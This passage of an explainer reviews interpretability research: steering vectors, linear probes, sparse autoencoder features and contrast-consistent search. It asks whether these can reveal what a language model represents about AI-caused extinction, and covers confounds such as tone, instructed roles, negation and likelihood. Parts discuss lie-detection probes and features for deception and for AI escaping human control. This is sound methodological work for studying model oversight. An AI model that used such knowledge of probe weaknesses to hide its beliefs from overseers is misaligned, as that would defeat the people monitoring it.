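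Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict where steering will work. One is whether the individual differences from step 4 point the same way, which he measured by their cosine similarity with s (1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). Datasets with higher average similarity steered better and had fewer items that moved the wrong way. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the average cosine would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 in the least. In the toy example it is 0.2, so the example would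 count as one of the less steerable datasets even though its average is perfectly clean.

The other predictor is the distance between the matching and non-matching activations along s, measured in standard deviations as in the miniature example. The two groups overlapped in datasets that steered poorly. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction that represents them well, though he notes that his evidence is correlational.

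The differences in the AI-danger dataset may be scattered because its items need not all concern the same claim. Rejecting a statement about research priorities may not change the activations in the same way as rejecting a forecast of extinction. How well a behaviour steers also appears to depend more on the dataset than on the model. When Tan and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a model of a different size and design, the datasets ranked similarly by steerability, with a rank correlation of 0.77. If a danger direction steers badly, a researcher should suspect the thousand statements before drawing conclusions about what the model represents.

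A direction that works on one form of prompt usually works on others, but less well. Tan and colleagues extracted directions using prompts without added instructions, then applied them to prompts where the user's message or the system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with and without the instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 across datasets for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Directions carried over somewhat better when the instructions had little effect on the model's unsteered answers. A direction may therefore work less well on a model that has been told what to say about AI.

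### Answering "as someone who" holds the view

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, using up to three of the following: the added answer letter, five worked examples, and an explicit instruction, which appears in four of the seven. In the AI-danger dataset, the instruction for the non-matching side is to respond "as someone who believes artificial intelligence could pose an existential risk to humanity". The instruction for the matching side is to respond as someone who does not believe this and who regards AI as inherently safe and beneficial. Both versions also specify which statements to answer with "Yes" and which with "No".

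Building a direction from these prompts means comparing two performances, such as the doomsday preacher's sermon and its opposite. The model takes each stance because the researcher asked for it, regardless of what the model represents as true.

The two roles are also not exact opposites. Someone can think that AI will never threaten human survival and still consider it harmful because of surveillance or lost jobs, but the reassuring role excludes this view. Only the worried role mentions oversight and fail-safe measures. The resulting direction might therefore reflect approval of the technology, or the vocabulary of regulation, as much as extinction.

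Directions from different prompt types were often far from parallel, even for the same dataset. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07, which is almost a right angle, to 0.86. Part of the reason is that some prompts end with an added answer letter, so their activations come from just after the model reads an answer, while the others come from just before it produces one.

Instructions also made the differences within a dataset agree much more closely. With instructions and no added letter, ten pairs of prompts were enough in most datasets to give a direction with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from the full data. With the added letter alone, most datasets needed about a hundred pairs to get above 0.9. The same two instructions precede every item, so every difference includes the difference in their wording, which can explain the closer agreement. The closer agreement did not improve steering.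 No prompt type was clearly better than the rest, and each one pushed between 29% and 43% of test items the wrong way.

The performed directions worked as well as the others, even though Braun tested all of them on plain items with no instruction. Some of what the model uses to play a person who fears AI therefore also affects how it ordinarily answers. The role may draw on the model's own way of representing the danger. It is equally possible that the ordinary answer is a kind of role too, or that both directions merely influence which option the model picks. Measuring steerability cannot distinguish between these explanations. Tan and colleagues, like Braun, measured how far steering moves an answer and did not set out to test whether a model endorses the view that AI is dangerous.

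### What a contrast between danger and safety mixes together

At least five things can differ between the two sides of such a contrast: the topic, how alarmed the text sounds, the stance it takes, the answer token, and the role the model has been told to play. The table compares three ways of building the groups, with the miniature example in the first column and Braun's prompts, with and without the instruction, in the other two.

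| What may vary | Alarming and reassuring sentences | One statement with opposite answers | Opposite instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Often differs | Cancels | Partly differs |
| Alarmed tone | Usually differs | Cancels within the statement | Differs |
| Stance | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Answer token | Absent | Cancels on average, if balanced | Cancels on average, if balanced |
| Instructed role | Absent | Absent | Differs |

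Stance differs in every column, so all three designs can find it. But only the paired answers do much to keep the other factors out, and the letter and word preferences show that those factors don't fully cancel even there. The role is absent from the second column only because the prompt doesn't assign one. The statements were first written as lines for a certain type of person, and the model may recognise that type.

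The tone of the statements used to build a direction can reappear in the text a model writes when researchers steer it with that direction. Adarsh and colleagues steered three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 11 datasets, including the one about AI danger. They had another language model score the resulting texts for 15 properties, such as formality, use of evidence and emotional tone. Scores changed significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, dataset and property. Steered texts became more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for that property and more contradictory in 91%. Emotional tone rose in some cases and fell in others.

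These figures combine steering toward a view with steering away from it. A rise in ambiguity in the combined figures therefore probably comes from disturbing the activations, whichever view the researcher pushed toward. So if a model writes a strange or feverish essay about AI after being steered along a danger direction, the essay is poor evidence that the model has moved toward the claim. The researcher needs to compare it with the effect of an equally strong push in the opposite direction.

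Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the changes in style without undoing the steering. They built a second direction for a given property, such as evaluative language, and added or subtracted it alongside the first. This restored the property to its original level in 78% of cases, and in those cases the model kept the same preferred option about 93% of the time. Style and stance are therefore at least partly separable in these models. The two kinds of direction were nearly at right angles in the middle layers, but this is an average over many properties and could hide positive and negative overlaps. The six properties they tried to restore did not include emotional tone, the property closest to alarm.

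### Labels from a coin toss

A probe may also succeed for a reason unrelated to the five factors. For each dataset, Braun trained two classifiers, a Fisher discriminant and a logistic regression, on 500 matching and 500 non-matching activations. Both separated the groups with little or no overlap, even for a dataset that produced poor steering. This appears to satisfy premise 1.

However, Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers. There were only 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers, so the classifiers could probably have separated the groups just as completely with random labels. The *width* of the gap is more informative, since it was smaller in datasets where steering worked poorly. The overlap along s is also more informative, because a difference of averages is much less able to fit chance patterns in the data. Still, premise 1 requires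 the direction to sort answers to statements that weren't used in training. Braun did test steering on new items, but that doesn't measure how well the direction sorts activations.

Testing on new examples shows whether a probe has memorised its training data, but not whether it has learned an arbitrary rule. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) addressed this problem. At the time, researchers often trained probes to recover grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random category and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these categories, because the researchers had made them up. A probe could still predict them on new sentences by recognising each word and applying the category it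 had learned for that word. More flexible probes did this much better than linear ones.

A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from what the probe learned in training rather than from the model's representations.

A researcher could apply the same idea to sentences about AI danger. She could list distinctive words in her texts, such as "extinction", "control", "jobs" and "assistant", randomly assign each word one of two labels, and give every sentence the label of the word it contains. If her probe reached 95% accuracy at separating danger from reassurance and 90% on the random labels, the 95% would be weak evidence that the activations encode that distinction, because information about which words a sentence contains would be enough for both results. If the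 probe reached only 55% on the random labels, she could be more confident that the activations encode the distinction in a form that is easy to use.

Paired answers allow a simpler check. A researcher can shuffle which answer counts as matching, retrain the probe and test it on new statements. The probe should do no better than chance. If it does better, the labels correlate with something other than stance.

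Even a highly selective probe may detect information that the model does not use. For example, a sentence's length might be easy to read from the activation at its full stop but have no effect on whether the model agrees with the sentence. Control tasks help establish that the information is in the model rather than in the probe, but they do not show that the model uses it.

### Features about dangerous AI

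All of these directions start from labels that a researcher has chosen. *Sparse autoencoders* find directions without such labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of components, called features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has a direction, and adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by how strongly the feature is active, approximately recovers the original activation. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mostly from the texts on which it is active.

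In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and published the results as *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including some related to the Golden Gate Bridge, coding errors, deception and the pursuit of power. When people asked the model about itself, one of the active features concerned an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity.

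Anthropic's researchers warned against reading this as a confession. They wrote that an active feature for AI posing a risk does not imply that the model has malicious goals, and that they did not know how the model used such features. They suggested one harmless possibility, that the model might need the concept of a dangerous AI to explain that it had been trained not to be one. The feature would then be active while the model was denying that it was a threat. They also distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

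Such a feature is useful independent evidence for the first two premises because nobody sorted sentences into danger and reassurance to find it, so it cannot be an artefact of that sorting. But a feature that is active in both warnings and denials represents the topic rather than the stance, and premise 2 requires a representation of the stance.

A feature's name is also less reliable than it looks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how researchers name features when there are millions of them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description, which scores well if it helps predict where else the feature will be active. This procedure does not test how the feature affects the output of the model that contains it, so researchers have to check that by steering. In Anthropic's best-known kind of demonstration,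 researchers fix a feature at several times its usual maximum and see what changes. With a feature for transport infrastructure turned up this way, the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

Ronge and colleagues could not repeat the experiments on Claude, whose internals are not public, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and openly available autoencoders. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was fragile, and whether it worked depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. Under their working definition, a feature represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the text and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. A feature for AI as a threat could meet both conditions in a model that rejects the claim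 that AI is a threat. Before relying on the feature's name, a researcher would want to know whether it is also active on reviews of robot films, articles about nuclear weapons, and essays arguing that AI is safe.

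## Directions built from true and false statements

A danger direction gives high scores to texts that assert AI danger, whether or not the model treats them as true. To find out what the model treats as true, a researcher can collect statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and find a direction that separates the true ones from the false ones. Her labels establish which end of the direction means "true". She then scores "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" along it.

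Researchers call such a direction a *truth direction*. The name can mislead, because the direction has only been shown to separate true from false statements in the data used to find it. Premise 3 also requires the direction to track what the model treats as true, even when the subject changes from cities to the future of AI. The main experiments used cities, companies, film reviews and sums, so applying their results to claims about AI danger is an extrapolation.

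### A search without labels

People can only label statements using what they already know, so nobody can label a forecast of extinction as true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use human labels. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

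1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Otherwise the probe would simply learn to tell the two words apart.
4. Train a linear probe to convert each activation to a number between 0 and 1. Call the result p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

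Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless one of the numbers is close to 0. Here are some invented values for the question "Will advanced AI cause human extinction?"

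| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.75 in the first row.

The third and fourth rows have the same loss, although they represent opposite answers to whether AI will cause extinction. So CCS finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both orientations and reported the higher accuracy, which only works for questions with known answers. For AI danger, a researcher would have to include some settled facts to orient the direction.

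The last row matters for a model that assigns extinction a probability of 10%. The correct probe outputs would be 0.1 for the claim and 0.9 for its negation, but outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 give a lower loss. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS could at best show which side a model takes, not how confident it is.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They excluded one model from the averages because it had been trained on most of those sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews did about as well on the other subjects as probes trained on those subjects, which suggested that the subjects shared a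 direction. Of the five models, CCS was least accurate on GPT-J, at 61.7%, the only model in the study that writes text from left to right as chatbots do.

In another test, a series of wrongly answered questions preceded the real one. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. A series of *correctly* answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore may not show that a probe can recover what a model knows while the model repeats errors.

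### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can behave consistently under negation. This contradicts the case for CCS, which was that few features other than truth would do so. For example, p⁺ can be 1 and p⁻ can be 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, with the values swapped when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. A perfect score on the CCS loss therefore doesn't show that CCS has found a feature that tracks truth.

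The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could count letters, or that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does find. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, CCS fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Many of the probes instead detected perfectly which word had been added. Two other label-free methods, which look for the direction of greatest variation or for natural clusters, failed in the same way.

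This can happen if a model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". "Banana" alone appears in both versions of a prompt and should cancel when the probe compares them, but the combinations do not cancel. In the steering experiments on paired answers, the effect of stance similarly depended on the letter that expressed it.

Farquhar and colleagues' next experiment is closer to the problem of AI danger. They told the model that everyone copies the answers of a character called Alice, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to the reviews. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented her opinion, because checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same result.

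They also tried a version in which Alice never states her opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while remaining accurate on everything else. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

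Texts about AI danger quote senators, laboratory heads and sceptical professors, and they differ in tone and in how technical they are. A researcher who ran CCS on them could get consistent, confident answers that tracked a speaker's opinion, the tone or the technical level instead of the truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS could fail even without a planted distraction. They tested it on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved very low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because the researcher chooses which end of the probe's scale counts as "true" and picks the more accurate option. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which sentence contained a negation, giving an average score of at least 0.97 to sentences without one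 and at most 0.04 to sentences with one. Step 3 should have removed this difference but evidently did not.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) partly answer these criticisms in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the two activations in each pair, which should remove any trace of which answer is true, and then cluster the pairs by these averages. In the banana experiment, this separates the banana prompts from the shed prompts. They then carry out step 3 within each cluster, so the combinations with "Banana" cancel too. On a model called Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random distracting words, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion.

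Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally did less harm than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the anti-capitalist Alice result on any of the three models they tried. Asking for the answers of a careful "Professor Smith" raised CCS accuracy on common misconceptions from 66% to 76%, and their clustering method barely changed either figure. The prompt had changed what the probe identified as truth, rather than introducing an irrelevant feature that clustering could remove. Laurito and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from a simulated character's.

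Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout their experiments. The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but the label-free search had found a different feature. This is a reason to train probes for claims about AI danger on statements from other subjects where correct labels are available.

### Labelled facts

Marks and Tegmark made their sets of labelled statements as unambiguous as possible. Each set uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". They chose only simple, uncontroversial facts that their models had almost certainly learned.

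They used *patching* to find where a model stores the relevant information. They gave the model two correctly labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", where the next token should be "FALSE". They also ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Copying the activations at the city's name had a large effect, as expected. Copying those at the end of the statement, including the full stop, also had a large effect, so they looked for a representation of truth there.

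Their simplest probe is the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones, calculated as in the miniature example. It was about as accurate as more elaborate probes at telling true statements from false ones, and changing activations along its direction had more effect on what the model said.

The directions from different templates did not always agree. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, true statements of the form "x is larger than y" lay at one end of a direction, and true statements of the form "x is smaller than y" lay at the other. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both lay at the same end. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models rely on cruder features, such as whether two things are closely associated. This feature picks out true statements about where cities are, because cities are closely associated with their countries,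 but it also gives a high score to the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China".

Decades of films and several years of open letters have also made AI and extinction closely associated. A probe that had learned association instead of truth could give "Advanced AI will cause human extinction" a high score even if the model represents the claim as false. The probe could also have learned how likely a text is, which is a separate confounder.

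*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way that learning to predict text could produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If an encyclopedia entry has been accurate so far, it will probably stay accurate, and a model that represents this can predict the text better. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small, one-layer transformer on text in which true and false statements were grouped like this. It first memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, and its predictions improved. Experiments on pretrained models supported the same pattern.

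If real truth directions form this way, they partly reflect whether a statement tends to appear near true or false statements in the training text. They should work well for statements about capitals and chemical elements. But claims that AI could wipe out humanity appear both in survey reports, beside accurate figures, and in pulp fiction, beside invented events. A model trained on both would get a mixed signal about whether these claims are true, whatever it might conclude from the arguments.

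### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, and trained it on statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects. They then tested it on a subject left out of training and on negated versions of the same statements. The ranges below cover three late layers of LLaMA 30B.

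| Training and test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, tested on the original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Other subjects, tested on negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All the original statements plus negated ones from the other column, tested on negated statements | 53–60% | 57–63% |

In the last row, the probe was trained on "The earth orbits the sun" and on hundreds of negated sentences about companies. It still did little better than guessing on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

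The probe's 37% accuracy on negated statements, in the second row, is worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it was often classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. *Truth is Universal* (Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, 2024) explained this with two directions instead of one. Along the *general truth direction*, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the *polarity direction*, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

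A second small example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can reverse a probe's true/false labels. The first number in h is the position along the general truth direction, and the second is the position along the polarity direction.

| Statement | Truth | h | Score with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 |
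| Paris is not in Australia. | true | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A researcher who trains a probe on only the first two statements gets the difference (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). The probe classifies affirmative statements correctly but gets every negated one wrong. If she trains on all four, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the polarity part cancels and the probe gets all four right.

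Suppose the model represents "Advanced AI will cause human extinction" as false. The activation is (−1, −2), and the probe trained on affirmative statements correctly scores it −5. The denial, "Advanced AI will not cause human extinction", is then a true negated statement at (1, −2), but the probe scores it −3. The probe therefore classifies both the claim and its denial as false. A researcher might conclude that the model has no coherent view, although the error comes from the probe's training data. If she had tested only the denial, she would have concluded that the model expects extinction.

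### Layers, instructions and difficulty

Bürger and colleagues worked with a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning it ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. By the middle layers it handled both kinds well. The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. After that, the general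 direction dominated. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who probes too early can get near-perfect results on her test set with a direction that fails on negated claims.

The directions also depended on whether the prompt asked if a statement was true. Poulis and colleagues compared activations from a bare statement with activations from the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two resulting directions were almost at right angles in some layers, while different ways of asking the question gave similar directions. Burns and colleagues had already warned that their method needs a model that both can evaluate whether a text is true and actively does so. When a model processes an editorial about extinction, nothing in particular prompts it to evaluate whether the text is true. Truth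 scores can also shift when other statements come first, which raises the question of whose view they reflect.

Asking the question also brought some directions closer together. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on the cities without the question and reached 0.96 with it. This is the most encouraging result for applying a truth direction to a new subject. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary, so the probe must have learned something fairly abstract.

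The probes did much worse when the new task was harder than the one they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues made the city statements harder by adding counting: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but in a different direction. A probe trained on sums with two operations also did poorly on sums with three.

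These are small models by the standards of 2026, and Marks and Tegmark found more agreement between directions in their largest model than in smaller ones. The harder statements were also longer, which might explain part of the drop. Poulis and colleagues looked only for directions at the last token, so they may have missed other ways a model represents truth.

It is unclear which of these tasks the extinction claim resembles. If a model only retrieves expert estimates that put the risk at 5% or 10%, evaluating the claim is a little like looking up a city. If it combines information about how fast AI is improving, whether developers can control it and how governments would respond, the task is much further from evaluating "Paris is in France" than evaluating a list of five cities is. In that case, a probe that fails to generalize from two cities to five should not be trusted on the extinction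 claim without further evidence.

### "Could" and "will"

An AI-danger claim also differs from the training statements in content, because it is about the future, is uncertain, and often includes a judgement about what matters. Small changes of wording can therefore change what a truth direction ought to show, even if the model consistently represents the chance of extinction from advanced AI as, say, 10%.

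| Statement | Stance | How the model should mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction. | danger | true |
| Advanced AI will cause human extinction. | danger | probably false (0.1) |
| Advanced AI could not cause human extinction. | reassurance | false |
| Advanced AI will not cause human extinction. | reassurance | probably true (0.9) |
| Advanced AI is too dangerous to build. | danger | depends on its values as well as the odds |

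The first four rows contain two danger statements and two reassuring ones, and the model should mark one of each as true or probably true. A danger probe should group the two danger statements together, but a truth probe should separate them. If a supposed truth probe gives high scores to both danger statements and low scores to both reassuring ones, either the model is very pessimistic or the probe is detecting stance rather than truth.

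The reverse result, in which the probe scores "could" above "will", is not conclusive, because the probe might only have learned that cautious sentences are usually more likely to be true than bold ones. The remedy is to train it on settled statements that include cautious false ones, such as "A triangle could have four sides", and bold ones that are true for any practical purpose, such as "The sun will rise tomorrow". If the probe has learned to sort these correctly, its scores on the extinction statements deserve more attention.

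Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand might still accept that AI *could* cause human extinction, because she can imagine a way for it to happen. A high score for the "could" statement is therefore compatible with almost any degree of concern. The "will" statement has a different problem, because without a date it can remain unresolved forever. "Advanced AI will cause human extinction before 2100" is a better test statement than either.

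The last row has no equivalent among the labelled facts. Two people can agree that the risk is 10% and disagree about whether AI is too dangerous to build, because one cares more about the diseases it might cure. A truth probe will still score the statement, since it scores any activation. The score might reflect what people generally approve of, or it might have no particular meaning.

### A score in the middle

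Suppose that the researcher takes all these precautions, and the probe gives "Advanced AI will cause human extinction before 2100" a score of 0.4. This score doesn't show that the model assigns extinction a 40% chance. The probe was trained only on statements labelled 0 or 1, all about facts the model had learned well, so nothing in that training connected a score of 0.4 with a 40% chance.

The model may have a moderate degree of belief, and the direction may register it. If so, the scores of related claims should be coherent, with extinction before 2030 scoring no higher than extinction before 2100. The researcher can also test the probe on statements with known odds, such as "This fair die will land on six" (1 in 6) and "This fair coin will land heads" (1 in 2). If the direction scores these in the right order, with about the right spacing, that is some evidence that it measures degrees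 of belief.

Another explanation is that the model has no opinion. Someone who has never heard of a village cannot say which country it is in, which is different from thinking that each of two countries has a 50% chance. A two-way probe cannot distinguish these cases. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad (2025) objected to two-way probes for this kind of reason in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They argued for more than two classes, so that a statement can be neither true nor false for the model. Their probe also reads the activations of many tokens instead of one. A researcher could train the third class on statements about invented villages and check whether the probe assigns the extinction claim to it. The probe might not do so even if the model has no view, because a famous and disputed claim differs from a claim about an unknown village.

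The score may also be uninformative about the model because the extinction claim is too unlike the statements the probe was trained on. Training on cities and chemical elements sets the probe's weights for the features that vary among such statements. An alarming claim about human extinction may differ from them in other features, whose weights are more or less arbitrary, and these can add up to 0.4 by accident. One way to detect this is to train twenty probes on different samples of facts. If they agree about new cities but give the extinction claim scores anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the average of 0.4 is meaningless. Agreement on the extinction claim would be reassuring, but twenty probes trained on similar facts can share the same mistake.

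### Probes trained on forecasts

Most of these difficulties come from training probes on settled facts and then applying them to claims about the future. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on forecasts instead. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. Its developer, Eternis, took part in the study. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer with a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers knew how each question had turned out, so they could train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was right.

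*Calibration* measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. Answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. The model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe. In two general-purpose models not trained for this kind of forecasting, using the probe instead of stated probabilities reduced the gap from 28.7 points to 5.4 in one and from 25.5 to 10.2 in the other.

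The probe's estimate also changed with the evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles or inserted misleading ones, then compared how the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. This suggests that the activations contain a graded signal that varies with the evidence, which a probe for degrees of belief would need.

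The probe's better calibration is less impressive than it first appears, because it came from the scale of the probe's numbers, which the probe had learned from actual outcomes. The forecaster's stated probabilities were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.758 against the probe's 0.756. The researchers repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state its confidence accurately, and this time they also adjusted the stated confidence to fit known results. The adjusted figures were slightly better calibrated than the probe, but the probe ranked answers better. It also ranked them better in one of the two general-purpose models after a check for leaked answers.

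The probe is hard to apply to the extinction claim, first because it estimates whether the model's *own answer* is correct. If the model answers "no" to "Will AI cause human extinction before 2100?" and the probe gives that answer a 90% chance of being right, the implied probability of extinction is 10%. If the model declines to answer, the probe has no answer to assess, so this method gives no probability. The probe would also need known outcomes to learn from, and nobody would be alive to record a "yes" to a question about human extinction. A researcher would have to train it on AI forecasts that do get resolved, such as whether a company will delay a model or whether a benchmark will fall by December, and hope that the scale carries over to extinction. In the study, the probe's gap grew from 4.4 points to 14.0 when it was applied to a different set of news questions.

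Good calibration may even make the probe a worse measure of what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a nephew who predicts share prices from the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. The news forecaster was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, so a probe trained on outcomes learns to output about 70% in such cases. If 93% was the model's real degree of belief, the probe measures that belief less accurately, even though its forecast is better.

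## Truth confused with likely text and with compliance

A truth probe learns whatever best predicts the labels in its training data. On settled facts, at least two properties besides truth correlate with those labels, and either could undermine premise 3. The first is how likely the text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is common in a model's training data and "The city of Paris is in Australia" is rare, so a probe could separate them by how expected the last word is. The second is compliance, or saying what the model is supposed to say. Developers train assistants to answer truthfully, so an assistant that states a falsehood usually also breaks a rule.

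It makes no difference for the Paris claim which of these three the probe has learned, but it could for the extinction claim. That claim is common in training text, and assistants have a customary way of answering questions about it. What a model represents as true may match neither the text nor the customary answer.

### True, likely and widely believed

Researchers can only label undisputed statements, which most writers believe. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could therefore detect "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" without losing accuracy on an ordinary test set. One of the sets they tested includes the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but isn't clearly true. If a researcher labels such sentences "true", a probe for what textbooks contain will score higher than a probe for truth.

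Searching without labels doesn't solve this, because a mixed property such as "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency rule behind CCS just as truth does.

Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with the statements they used. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the linear "truth" found in earlier studies as consistency with most examples in the training data.

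Marks and Tegmark controlled for likelihood. They had a model write 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, each up to 100 tokens long, and end each one with either its most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Most of this text, such as the start of a market report on sweaters, makes no factual claim, so a probe trained on it can learn likelihood but has no truth labels. They then tested the probe on statements known to be true or false.

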